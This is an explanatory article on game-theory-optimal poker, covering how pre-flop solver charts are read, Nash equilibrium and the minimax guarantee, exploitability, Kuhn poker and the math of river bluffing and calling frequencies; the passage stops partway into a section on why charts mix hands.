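# Game-theory-optimal poker: what equilibrium strategies are, how solvers compute pre-flop charts, and how play is judged against them

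## The game, its hidden cards and how to read a pre-flop chart

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on cards that their opponents cannot see. Game-theory-optimal (GTO) play means following an equilibrium strategy, which is roughly one that a player has no reason to abandon as long as the opponents keep to theirs. Programs called solvers compute close approximations to such strategies. Their best-known product is the pre-flop chart, a grid that shows how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand.

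Émile Borel and John von Neumann did their founding work in game theory partly to find a mathematical rationale for bluffing in poker, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). They worked with tiny invented poker games. Most poker players today play Texas hold'em, and the charts they study are mostly for its no-limit form.

### How a hand runs

Two players start the hand by posting forced bets, the small blind and the big blind. The big blind is normally twice the small blind and is the unit of stakes. Each player then receives two private cards, and the first round of betting, the pre-flop round, takes place before any shared cards are dealt. The dealer then turns up three shared cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. If at least two players remain at the end, they show their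 cards, and the player with the best five-card hand from their two private and five shared cards wins the pot. From weakest to strongest, the hands are high card, one pair, two pair, three of a kind, straight (five ranks in sequence), flush (five cards of one suit), full house (three of a kind plus a pair), four of a kind and straight flush.

A player who faces no bet can check (pass) or bet. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. "No-limit" refers to the size of bets. In computer poker competitions, a bet may be any whole amount from a minimum (the big blind or the size of the previous bet) up to everything the player has left (Johanson, 2013, *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*). Committing everything is known as going all-in. Pre-flop, the first raise is known as an open. A re-raise is known as a 3-bet because the big blind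 counts as the first bet and the open as the second.

Seats matter because they fix the order of play. A marker called the button moves one place clockwise after each hand, and the two players to its left post the blinds. Before the flop, the player to the left of the big blind acts first, from a seat called "under the gun". On later rounds, the first remaining player to the left of the button starts, so the player on the button acts last, after seeing what everybody else did. Players call this being in position. In heads-up play, which is between two players, the player on the button posts the small blind, acts first before the flop and acts last on every later round (*PokerSkill*, 2026, appendix).

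The right way to play a hand also depends on stack depth, the number of big blinds a player has available to bet. Between two players, only the smaller stack counts, because neither can win more than that from the other. *SpinGPT* (2025) describes a language model trained for short tournaments in which each player starts with 25 big blinds. In matches with 200 big blinds, the model lost heavily at first because it kept going all-in in spots where that is right with 25 big blinds but a serious mistake with 200. Very short stacks leave few reasonable choices, and *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites a common rule that below about 8 big blinds a player should either go all-in or fold.

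Casinos and poker sites usually take a cut of the pot, called the rake. The Nevada Gaming Commission caps it at 10 percent of the sums wagered in a hand, and New Jersey's regulations, as reproduced by Justia, also set a 10 percent limit on percentage rakes. Without a rake, poker is a zero-sum game, meaning the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. For example, if the small blind folds at once in a heads-up game without rake, that player loses half a big blind and the other gains the same amount. But if the two play a pot of 20 big blinds and the house keeps 5 percent, the winner collects 19 and the players together lose one big blind. *AI Poker Tutorial* leaves out fees so that it can treat two-player poker as zero-sum, as most theoretical work does.

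### From 1,326 hands to 169 cells

A 52-card deck contains 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 different two-card hands. No suit outranks another in hold'em, so before the flop the ace and king of hearts are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of clubs. Only the two ranks and whether the suits match matter, so the hands can be grouped into 169 types without losing any information relevant to pre-flop play.

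| Kind of hand | Types | Combinations in each | All combinations | Share of hands dealt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, such as 99 | 13 | 6 | 78 | 5.9% |
| Suited, such as AKs | 78 | 4 | 312 | 23.5% |
| Offsuit, such as AKo | 78 | 12 | 936 | 70.6% |
| Total | 169 | | 1,326 | 100% |

The number of combinations for each hand follows from the four suits. There are six ways to pick two nines out of four. An ace and king of the same suit have four combinations, one per suit. An ace and king of different suits have twelve, since each of the four aces can go with any of the three kings of other suits.

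Only the pre-flop round has such a short list. By Johanson's count, after the same kind of merging, a player can have 1,286,792 distinct views of the cards on the flop and more than 2.4 billion on the river.

The chart arranges the 169 types in a square of 13 rows and 13 columns, both ordered from ace down to two. Pairs lie on the diagonal, from AA in the top left corner to 22 in the bottom right. NTPoker's *How to Read Hand Range Charts* describes the usual conventions for position and colour. Suited hands are in the upper right half and offsuit hands in the lower left. Red means raise, green means call and blue means fold. If a cell has more than one colour, the width of each colour shows how often to take that action.

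This layout misleads beginners because all the cells are the same size, even though an offsuit cell stands for three times as many hands as a suited one. Suited hands fill 46 percent of the cells but make up less than a quarter of the hands a player receives. A player following a chart that looks half red may therefore raise much less than half the time.

### A cell with two colours

Suppose the cell for A5o reads "raise 60%, fold 40%". A player who holds an ace and a five of different suits in that situation should choose at random with those probabilities, for example by drawing a random number from 1 to 100 and raising if it is 60 or below. A rule that sets probabilities for the available actions is called a mixed strategy, and a rule that always picks the same action is called a pure strategy.

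According to *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026), any two actions that a hand takes with positive probability at an equilibrium earn the same on average, apart from the solver's approximation error. If raising earned more than folding, the player could gain by raising every time. The 60 percent is therefore not a degree of confidence that raising is better. The frequencies matter because they affect the opponent's choices.

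The raising frequency in a cell also affects the next chart. A5o has 12 combinations, so a player who raises it 60 percent of the time reaches the next decision with the equivalent of 7.2 combinations. NTPoker shows this by colouring only part of a cell's height, so a hand that the player raised half the time fills half its cell in the chart for facing a 3-bet.

Each chart covers only one situation, defined by the number of players, the stack depth, the seat, the rake, and the actions and bet sizes so far. Changing any of these can change the frequencies.

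### Ranges, equity and expected value

A player's range is the set of hands they may hold at some point, each with its probability. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, *Pre-flop Analysis*, explain the shorthand players use for ranges. QQ+ means queens or any higher pair, and A4s+ means every suited ace from ace-four up. The size of a range is the number of card combinations in it. TT+ and AQ+ together contain 30 pairs, 8 suited hands and 24 offsuit hands, for a total of 62, or 4.7 percent of the 1,326 possible combinations. Mixed cells count in proportion to their frequency, so adding A5o at 60 percent brings the total to 69.2.

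A player's own cards reduce the number of hands an opponent could hold. A player with one ace knows that only three remain, which make three possible pairs instead of six. The opponent is therefore half as likely to hold a pair of aces as one would estimate from the chart alone. Players call the ace a blocker.

Equity is the average share of the pot a hand would win if the dealer turned over all the remaining cards with no more betting, counting a tie as half a win. Poker Academy's *Equity calculator* gives a pair of aces about 82 percent against a pair of kings before the flop. Equity against a range is the average over the hands in that range. The MIT slides give ace-ten 63 percent against any two cards.

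But players do bet again, and the share of the pot they collect can then differ from their equity. In an example from Poker Academy's *Equity realization (EQR) in poker*, the big blind calls an open from the button, and its range has 41 percent equity on the flop. After the later betting, that range wins only 33 percent of the pot.

So the quantity that decides between actions is expected value (EV), the average number of chips that an action wins or loses. The MIT slides work through a case from a heads-up tournament pot. The blinds are 125 and 250, and each player has also paid an ante (a small compulsory contribution) of 25, which makes a pot of 425. The small blind holds nine-six offsuit and can go all-in or fold. The big blind started the hand with only 1,100 chips. Suppose the big blind calls with any pair, any ace and any two different cards from ten to king, which comes to 27.6 percent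 of hands. Against that range nine-six has 34.26 percent equity. A call leads to a gain of 1,250 chips or a loss of 950, and a fold gives the small blind the 425 already in the middle:

EV(all-in) = 0.724 × 425 + 0.276 × (0.3426 × 1,250 − 0.6574 × 950) ≈ 253.5 chips

Folding has an EV of 0 because chips already in the pot count as gone. Going all-in has an EV of 253.5 chips because the opponent usually folds. The hand is weak and loses about two times in three when the opponent calls.

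An action's EV is always calculated against some opposing strategy, so this result depends on the guess about the opponent. If the big blind called only with TT+ and AQ+, the all-in would be worth at least 360 chips even if nine-six never won a showdown.

### Win rates and their units

Players convert chips into big blinds (bb) to compare results across stakes, and state win rates in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Research papers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand or mbb/g, where g stands for "game" and means one hand. A win rate of 1 bb/100 is a hundredth of a big blind per hand, or 10 mbb/hand.

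Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, put the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 bb/100, or 50 mbb per hand. They report that the poker program of their company, GTO Wizard, beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100; *PokerSkill* gives the same result as 194 mbb per hand. According to *SpinGPT*, a player who always folds heads-up loses 75 bb/100. Such a player loses half a big blind on one hand and a whole one on the next, which averages 0.75 bb per hand if the opponent never folds first. Anyone who loses more than 75 bb/100 would do better by folding every hand.

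### Why one hand cannot be solved alone

A small blind holding two queens does not know which of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible hands the big blind holds. Each of those hands creates a different position, and the queens are far ahead in some and far behind in others, but the small blind cannot tell them apart. Together these positions form one information set, which is the set of all positions that a player cannot distinguish given the cards and actions he or she has seen. A strategy must therefore assign the same action probabilities to every position in an information set.

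In chess, a player can in principle find the best move from the current position and its possible continuations, without considering how the game got there or what might have happened in other lines of play. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a toy game to show that this no longer holds when information is hidden.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal chance, and only the first player sees it. She can sell the coin, which on average earns her $0.50 if it shows heads and costs her $0.50 if it shows tails. Or she can play on, and the second player guesses the side. She loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

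If he always guesses heads, she sells when the coin shows heads and plays when it shows tails, for an average of $0.75. If he always guesses tails, she does the reverse and averages $0.25. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. On average, playing then earns her $0.50 with heads and loses her $0.50 with tails, the same as selling, so her overall average is zero. He cannot push it lower, because she can average zero by always selling.

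Swapping the two selling prices, so that tails is the lucky side, changes his best strategy to guessing heads three quarters of the time. The part of the game in which he guesses still has the same coin, guesses and payoffs. Only the value of selling has changed, and she has already turned that option down by the time he acts. He still needs to know its value because it determines which coins she would have played on with.

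A big blind facing an all-in is in the guesser's position. Whether to call with king-nine depends on which hands the small blind goes all-in with. The small blind's choice of those hands depends on what each could have earned by folding or raising less, and on how often the big blind calls across the whole range, not just with king-nine. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the same regress in general terms: a player has to consider every situation the opponent might be in, and in each of those the opponent has to consider every situation the player might be in. The chart's cell for king-nine therefore comes from a calculation over both players' whole ranges at once.

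## What an equilibrium strategy is and what it guarantees

The big blind's calling range and the small blind's all-in range depend on each other, so a solver has to find a pair of strategies where neither player can win more chips by changing their own strategy while the other's stays fixed.

### Best responses and equilibrium

The two players' strategies, σ₁ and σ₂, each assign a probability to every available action at every information set. When the players use these strategies, player 1 wins an average of u(σ₁, σ₂) chips per hand. In a zero-sum game, player 2 wins −u(σ₁, σ₂).

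A best response to σ₂ is a strategy that earns player 1 as much as possible against σ₂. There can be several, because two actions at the same information set can have the same value (Burch, 2017, *Time and Space*).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (σ₁\*, σ₂\*) in which each strategy is a best response to the other. For every σ₁ and σ₂:

u(σ₁, σ₂\*) ≤ u(σ₁\*, σ₂\*) ≤ u(σ₁\*, σ₂)

The left half means that player 1 cannot gain by being the only one to change strategy. The right half means that player 2 cannot either, since any change player 2 makes leaves player 1 with at least as much as before.

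In Brown and Sandholm's coin game, the first player either sells the coin or lets the second player guess heads or tails. If he guesses heads with probability q, her best response earns her |q − ¼| dollars on average, which is 25 cents if q is ½ and nothing if q is ¼. She averages exactly zero whatever he does, as long as she lets him guess equally often when the coin is heads and when it is tails. Always selling and always letting him guess both meet that condition, and each forms a Nash equilibrium with his strategy of guessing heads a quarter of the time.

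### The minimax theorem and the guarantee

Suppose player 1 had to announce a strategy before player 2 chose one. Player 1 would pick the strategy with the best worst-case payoff, which is max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂). If player 2 had to announce first, player 1 would get min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, σ₂). Player 1 can't do worse by going second, so the first value is never larger than the second. In rock-paper-scissors, if players must name a definite throw, whoever announces first always loses, so the gap between the two values is as wide as possible.

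In 1928 von Neumann proved that the gap disappears once players may announce probabilities:

max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, σ₂) = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game to player 1. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) presents it as showing that, under optimal play, it makes no difference whether a player goes first or second in a zero-sum game. The theorem also covers games with hidden information, so it applies to heads-up poker.

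The guarantee follows from the two halves of the equilibrium condition. Let u\* be player 1's payoff at some equilibrium. The right half means that σ₁\* earns player 1 at least u\* against every opponent. The left half means that no strategy earns more than u\* against σ₂\*, so no strategy has a worst case better than u\*. Therefore u\* equals v, the best worst case. Every equilibrium thus has the same payoff, and player 1's equilibrium strategy earns at least v against anyone, even an opponent who knows it in advance. The same argument gives player 2 at least −v. *The relation between eigenvalue/eigenvector and matrix game* (2020) also proves the converse, that if each player's strategy has the best possible worst case, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

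Two players who study with different solvers may learn strategies from different equilibria. Player 1's strategy earns at least v, and player 2's strategy keeps player 1 from earning more than v, so player 1 earns exactly v. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this pair of strategies is also an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are in this sense interchangeable, which means the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to use.

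The value v is usually not zero in poker because one seat is better than the other. But if the button is worth v chips a hand, the big blind is worth −v, so a player who takes each seat once has a total value of zero. Burch gives this as the reason heads-up players swap blinds after every hand. A player with an equilibrium strategy for both seats can therefore expect at least to break even over a match, though luck can still decide a short one. The values cancel exactly only if both hands start with the same stacks, as they do in the form of the game Burch uses, which resets the stacks after every hand.

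These guarantees require two players and a fixed total to divide. Otherwise, Burch notes, there is no unique value and equilibrium strategies need not be interchangeable. Strictly speaking, even a rake breaks the fixed-total condition. Without these conditions, an equilibrium also need not be a good outcome. Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory And Poker Solvers* describes a group that plays every day at a casino with a 5 percent rake, although one next door charges 4 percent and has free parking. They would all be better off next door, but staying is an equilibrium because anyone who moved alone would have no game to join.

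### Near-equilibrium and exploitability

Solvers stop before they reach an exact equilibrium, so players need a measure of how far off a strategy is. The exploitability of a single strategy σ₁ is the gap between the value and the strategy's worst case:

exploitability(σ₁) = v − min over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂)

It is zero exactly when σ₁ belongs to some equilibrium. For the guesser in the coin game it is |q − ¼| dollars, so guessing each way half the time, which looks safest, costs him 25 cents a game against an opponent who knows he is doing it.

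An ε-equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If the small blind could gain 6 mbb a hand by switching to a best response and the big blind could gain 2, the pair is a 6-mbb equilibrium. Burch defines the exploitability of the pair as the average of what the two best responses earn. In a zero-sum game, this equals the average of the two possible gains, here 4 mbb. A perfect counter-player who alternated seats against someone using these strategies would win that much per hand on average, or 0.4 bb/100 in the units players use.

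### From Borel to "GTO"

In notes published between 1921 and 1927, Borel asked whether a player can mix methods of play to break even whatever the opponent does. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, traces how his answer changed. Borel first showed that a player can do this in symmetric games with three methods of play, and expected it to fail with more. Two years later he had worked out the case of five methods and thought seven would probably work as well, but he still expected larger games to fail. By 1926 he was leaving the question open.

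Von Neumann presented his work in Göttingen in December of that year and published the general proof in 1928. He wrote that he had learned of Borel's notes only when his paper was already in page proofs. In 1953 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet argued that Borel was the real founder of game theory. Von Neumann disagreed because, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports, he thought game theory could not exist until somebody had proved the minimax theorem.

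Von Neumann returned to poker in his 1944 book with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* describes their simplified version, in which each player receives a number between 0 and 1 instead of cards and there is one round of betting. In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, regardless of the number of players and whether their gains and losses cancel out. His definition requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The guarantee against all opponents comes from von Neumann's theorem and does not hold in all the games Nash's proof covers.

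Poker researchers were using the word "optimal" by 2003, when Billings, Burch and colleagues, in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, computed strategies for heads-up limit hold'em, the form with fixed bet sizes. They called their results "pseudo-optimal" because they had to simplify the game drastically. It is unclear which player first said "game theory optimal". According to Frontier Economics' *Nashing in*, it was the generation that learned the game online that took Nash strategies seriously, and players called them "game theory optimal". Acevedo (2022) acknowledges in *Exploring Modern Poker Theory* that poker players use the term loosely, as a synonym for Nash equilibrium.

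### What equilibrium play earns

The "optimal" in GTO means having the best worst-case result, so another strategy may win more against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each throw a third of the time. Against somebody who always throws paper, it wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average of zero, while always throwing scissors would win every round.

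Equilibrium play can do better than break even because it has an advantage over opponents who make "pure mistakes", meaning plays that should never happen. The Card Player column acknowledges this advantage, but it also comes close to the view, held by some players, that equilibrium play can only break even when it claims that learning solver solutions "avoids losses, but doesn't produce wins". Rock-paper-scissors is a poor guide here because it has no such mistakes. All three throws belong to the equilibrium mix and earn zero against it. In poker, most hands have at least one available action that does worse than the others.

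The profit can be written down exactly. Against an equilibrium strategy, an opponent falls short of the value by the sum, over all their decisions, of

(probability of reaching the decision) × (EV of the best action − EV of the action taken)

with every EV measured against the equilibrium strategy and assuming best play afterwards. An opponent who makes a mistake worth 0.3 bb once every ten hands loses 0.03 bb a hand, or 3 bb/100. PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026), an account of a video by GTO Wizard, has an example from pre-flop play. A big blind 3-bets only with a pair of aces and just calls with kings, queens and ace-king. The small blind need not notice. Those other hands would have earned more by following the balanced strategy, and the big blind loses the difference.

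Bluffing at the wrong frequency, however, can lose nothing against an equilibrium opponent. Suppose a player bets 50 chips into a pot of 100 on the river, and the opponent holds a hand that beats only a bluff. In Card Player's example, a quarter of the bets are bluffs at equilibrium and the opponent calls about two times in three. A bluff then wins 100 chips a third of the time and loses 50 two thirds of the time, so it averages zero, the same as giving up. A player who bluffs far too often, say with half of all bets, therefore loses nothing to an opponent who keeps calling two times in three. An opponent who noticed and called every time would gain about 17 chips more per bet, but would become exploitable too.

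Billings and colleagues' matches between programs show both effects. PsOpti1 was one of their approximations to equilibrium and did not study its opponent. Aadapti was a fairly simple program that slowly learned its opponent's habits. Poki was an older program of theirs with well-known weaknesses in two-player games.

| Opponent | PsOpti1's win rate | Aadapti's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always raises | 63.5 bb/100 | 261.5 bb/100 |
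| Always calls | 54.6 bb/100 | 90.5 bb/100 |
| Poki | 4.7 bb/100 | 55.0 bb/100 |
| Each other | 25.1 bb/100 | −25.1 bb/100 |

PsOpti1 beat every opponent here, including Aadapti, without adapting, but it won much less than Aadapti did from the three weaker opponents. Each match lasted at least 20,000 hands, so luck is unlikely to explain the large gaps. PsOpti1 only crudely approximated an equilibrium strategy, and an exact one would have had different results. How much an exact equilibrium strategy wins from people depends on how often they make outright mistakes. Billings and colleagues had preliminary evidence that weaker players make enough of them to matter and that very good players may not make many.

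The guarantee of GTO play covers every opponent, although another common objection is that GTO play assumes a perfect one. PokerNews describes it as the best strategy against someone who knows exactly how you play every hand, but that opponent is only the worst case in the calculation.

In a comment on *TPE Theory*, the poker coach Andrew Brokos answered a reader whose opponents almost never bet more than the pot, although the solver had assumed that they sometimes would. The reader asked whether the solver's response to their ordinary bets was still right, since those bets must come from a different range. Brokos replied that it might not be the best response to that particular bet, but that the player's overall EV would be no lower than the solver's figure. The player makes up any loss there elsewhere, mostly because the opponents are not using their large bets well. Running the solver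 again without the large bet would give a strategy that earns at least as much against these opponents. The guarantee applies to the average over the whole game, so a player following the strategy can still make a poor call in a particular spot.

A game can also have more than one GTO strategy. The first player in the coin game has infinitely many, and all of them earn zero. In any two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategies all earn the same amount against an equilibrium opponent, but they can earn quite different amounts when the opponent makes a mistake.

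### Replies to moves that should never happen

The difference is easiest to see after a move that no equilibrium opponent would make. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) studies a tiny poker game in which each player puts 50 cents into the pot. Player 1 is equally likely to hold a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and can check, bet $1 or bet $2. Player 2 does not know which hand it is and can call or fold. At equilibrium, player 1 bets $2 with every winning hand and two thirds of the losing ones, and player 2 calls that bet a third of the time.

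Player 1 never bets $1, but player 2 still needs a plan for it. Let c be the probability of calling that bet. With a winning hand, player 1 averages $1.17 by betting $2 and 0.50 + c by betting $1. With a losing hand, checking costs 50 cents and betting $1 averages 0.50 − 2c. Any c from ½ to ⅔ makes the $1 bet no better than the alternatives, so every one of these calling rates belongs to an equilibrium. They differ in how much they charge player 1 for the mistake:

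| Player 2 calls the $1 bet | Cost to player 1 with a winning hand | Cost to player 1 with a losing hand |
|---|---|---|
| ½ of the time | 16.7 cents | 0 |
| 5/9 of the time | 11.1 cents | 11.1 cents |
| ⅔ of the time | 0 | 33.3 cents |

If player 1 makes the small bet only with winning hands, a player 2 who calls two thirds of the time gains nothing from the mistake. More generally, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) warn in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that after an opponent makes a big mistake, an equilibrium strategy may lose everything it has gained. They give an example of a small zero-sum game in which an equilibrium strategy misses a payoff of 5. This is possible because equilibrium only requires that the opponent not profit from the unexpected move.

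Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions, known as refinements, to rule out foolish replies. Most start from the idea of a trembling hand, which requires every action to have at least a tiny probability. Every part of the game then occurs now and then, so each reply has to make sense. The refined equilibrium is what remains as these probabilities shrink to zero. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a player allows only for the opponent's future mistakes, while in an extensive-form perfect equilibrium, a player also allows for their own.

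Ganzfried shows that these definitions do not settle his example. Player 1 may tremble more often with one hand than with the other, and depending on how much more often, any calling rate between ½ and ⅔ can be justified. His own refinement requires only that player 1 bet $1 with some tiny total probability, and lets player 1 choose which hands to do it with. Player 1 would choose the hand with which the mistake costs less, so player 2 does best to make the two costs equal by calling 5/9 of the time. This is a sensible default when player 2 knows nothing else. If player 2 knows that this opponent bets small with weak hands, player 2 should call more often, and Ganzfried agrees that players should use such information.

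Refinements also matter to programs that recompute their strategy in the middle of a hand. These programs start from a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then solve a modified version of the remaining game, designed to protect them against an opponent who may have played differently earlier on. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives the example of a guessing game in which one player may also forfeit, which is always worse than guessing. If the blueprint forfeits half the time, it is still an equilibrium of one standard form of the modified game, so the program may go on forfeiting. In the paper's tests on several benchmark games, selecting a refined equilibrium instead reduced the exploitability of the overall strategy by more than 50 percent in some cases, with little extra computation.

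## Why equilibrium play bluffs and randomizes

The examples so far gave bluffing and calling rates without deriving them. Those rates are easiest to derive in games small enough to solve by hand. Kuhn described one such game, with three cards and a single bet, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) and found all its equilibria. Researchers still use the game, known as Kuhn poker, as a test case.

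### Kuhn poker

The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can end the hand by checking or can bet one chip, in which case the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if there was a bet and a call, and one chip otherwise.

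Several decisions are easy. A player should never call with a jack, because it always loses, or fold a king, because it always wins. After a check, the second player should always bet a king. Betting a queen gains nothing, because an opponent with a jack will fold and one with a king will call. Kuhn counted 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second, and arguments like these reduce them to 8 and 4. The remaining questions are how often to bluff with a jack, how often to call with a queen, and whether the first player should bet a king or check it in the hope of a bluff.

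Suppose the first player bets every king and never bluffs. A second player with a queen knows that a bet means a king, and folds. The first player should then bluff with every jack. Half the time the opponent has a queen and folds, so the first player wins a chip instead of losing one. The other half, the opponent has a king and the first player loses two chips instead of one. On average, bluffing is half a chip better than checking.

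Always bluffing fails as well. A bet is then as likely to come from a jack as from a king, so calling with a queen breaks even while folding loses a chip. The second player should therefore call every time, and each bluff loses two chips instead of one. The first player should then stop bluffing, which brings back the original problem. As long as the first player bets every king, the bluffing rate must be between never and always.

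*AI Poker Tutorial* finds the rates one hand at a time by setting the values of two actions equal. Let a be the probability that the first player bets a jack, and k the probability of betting a king.

A second player who holds a queen and faces a bet can risk one chip to win the three in the pot. Jacks and kings are equally likely, so calling and folding are worth the same when

3a = k

The first player must therefore bet kings three times as often as jacks.

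Now take the first player's jack. A bluff wins the two chips in the pot if a queen folds, and costs one chip if a queen or a king calls. If the second player calls with a queen with probability q, bluffing and checking are worth the same when

2(1 − q) = q + 1, so q = 1/3

If the first player checks a queen and faces a bet, the second player has either a king, which they always bet, or a jack, which they bet with probability j. A call again risks one chip to win three, so calling and folding have the same expected value when 3j = 1, or j = 1/3.

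The last condition concerns the second player's jack after a check. The first player may hold a queen, which never bets, or a king, which checks with probability 1 − 3a. If the first player calls with a queen with probability c, bluffing and checking are worth the same when

2(1 − c) = c + (1 − 3a), so c = a + 1/3

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets | a | 0 | 3a |
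| First player calls after checking | 0 | a + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The number a can be anything from 0 to 1/3, since 3a cannot exceed 1. The first player can choose any value in this range because betting a king is worth the same as checking it. Betting wins an extra chip when the second player calls with a queen, which they do with a third of their queens. Checking wins an extra chip when the second player bluffs with a jack, which they do with a third of their jacks. With a = 1/3, the first player bets every king and a third of the jacks. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to exploit weak play, uses the a = 1/3 equilibrium as its reference. With a = 0, the first player never bluffs but also has to check every king.

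Kuhn proved that the second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes calling a bet with a third of queens. If the second player called with more of them, the first player could profit by betting every king, and if the second player called with fewer, the first player could profit by bluffing with every jack.

The value of the game is the same for every a, and a = 0 makes it easy to compute because the first player then checks everything. With a jack, the first player loses one chip whichever card the opponent has. A queen averages a gain of 2/3 of a chip against a jack and a loss of 4/3 against a king. A king averages a gain of 4/3 against a jack and exactly 1 against a queen. The six deals are equally likely, so the average is

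(−1 − 1 + 2/3 − 4/3 + 4/3 + 1) / 6 = −1/18

The first player loses about 5.6 chips per hundred hands. Kuhn thought this was probably because the first player has to take the initiative.

### A bet on the final round

Larger games have far too many hands for this approach, but a simple model covers many of them on the last round of betting. The pot contains P chips. One player has either the best hand or nothing and can bet b chips. The other has a middling hand, which players call a bluff-catcher because it beats only a bluff. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, starts from this model and extends it in several directions.

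Let x be the share of bluffs among the bets. A call wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against the best hand, so calling and folding are worth the same when

x(P + b) = (1 − x)b, which gives x = b / (P + 2b)

Let c be the share of bluff-catchers that call. A bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses b when the opponent calls, so bluffing and giving up are worth the same when

(1 − c)P = cb, which gives c = P / (P + b)

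Players call this the minimum defence frequency.

Suppose the pot is 100 chips and the bettor has 30 winning hands:

| | Half-pot bet (50 chips) | Pot-sized bet (100 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs among all bets | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Bluffs alongside 30 winning hands | 10 | 15 |
| Bluff-catchers that call | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Average won by a winning hand | 133 chips | 150 chips |

A caller breaks even on average against either bet. Against the pot-sized bet, the caller wins 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 the rest of the time. Against the half-pot bet, the caller wins 150 a quarter of the time and loses 50 the rest of the time. *New Kids on the Block Bet*, an article on professional player Phil Galfond's website, gives an example in which the shared cards are king, nine, nine, seven and four, and the bettor bets the pot. The bettor has four of a kind, with the other two nines, two thirds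 of the time, and a six and a five that missed a straight one third of the time. The opponent should call with half the bluff-catchers.

Bluffing raises the bettor's average winnings even though each bluff averages zero. Suppose the 30 winning hands are among 100 equally likely hands. If the bettor always checked, they would win the 100-chip pot 30 times in 100, for an average of 30 chips. With pot-sized bets, the bettor bets 45 hands, 15 of them bluffs. The opponent does no better by calling than by folding, so the bettor averages as much as if the opponent folded to all 45 bets, which is 45 chips. The extra 15 chips come from calls against the winning hands. If the bettor never bluffed, an opponent who noticed would stop calling, and the bettor's average would fall back to 30 chips.

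A larger bet earns more in this model, and Ferguson and Ferguson cite a proof that the bettor should always bet the maximum. This result depends on the bettor knowing which hands are certain to win. In von Neumann's game, which uses numbers instead of cards, even a strong hand may lose to a better one. Spears (2026) notes in *Limit Continuous Poker* that if the bet size is fixed in advance, the bettor does best when the bet equals the pot.

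Von Neumann's game also shows that the calling formula applies only to hands that can reliably beat a bluff. With a pot-sized bet, the bettor bluffs with the worst ninth of hands and bets the best two ninths for value. The caller's worst ninth can't reliably beat even a bluff, so the formula applies to the other eight ninths. The caller calls with half of those, or four ninths of all hands, and folds the remaining five ninths. Someone who called with half of all hands would call too often.

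Mobius Poker Coaching's *The Three Pillars of Poker Theory* reports that strategies from the solver PioSOLVER also usually call about 5 percent less on the river than the formula suggests. It attributes this to the fact that a bluff has to do better than checking, and a weak hand that checks sometimes wins.

### The indifference principle

Ferguson and Ferguson call the reasoning behind these derivations the Indifference Principle. If an opponent's equilibrium strategy mixes several actions, a player should choose frequencies that make those actions equally good for the opponent. The bettor's bluffing rate therefore depends on the price of a call, and the caller's calling rate depends on how much a bluff risks and how much it can win.

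In the final-round game, the equilibrium calling rate stays the same even when the bettor is more likely to have a strong hand, because the bettor adjusts the number of bluffs. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (Friedman, 1971) works out the case in which the bettor has the winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the pot. The bettor should bluff with one losing hand in six, and the opponent should call half the time. If the winning hand were half as common, there would be about half as many bluffs, and the opponent would still call half the time.

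If the bettor has the winning hand more than two thirds of the time, there aren't enough losing hands to make up a third of pot-sized bets. The bettor then bets every hand, and the opponent always folds.

Kuhn varied the size of the bet in his game and found that when it is two chips, equal to the pot, there is an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs. A pot-sized bluff has to succeed at least half the time to avoid losing money, but when a player has a jack, the opponent has a king half the time. Even if the opponent always folded a queen, the bluff would only break even. At this bet size, the value of the game is zero.

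### Why solver charts mix hands

The actions in a mixed cell have equal value, so their values alone do not determine how often to take each one. The frequencies must also combine with those for other hands to leave the opponent nothing to exploit.

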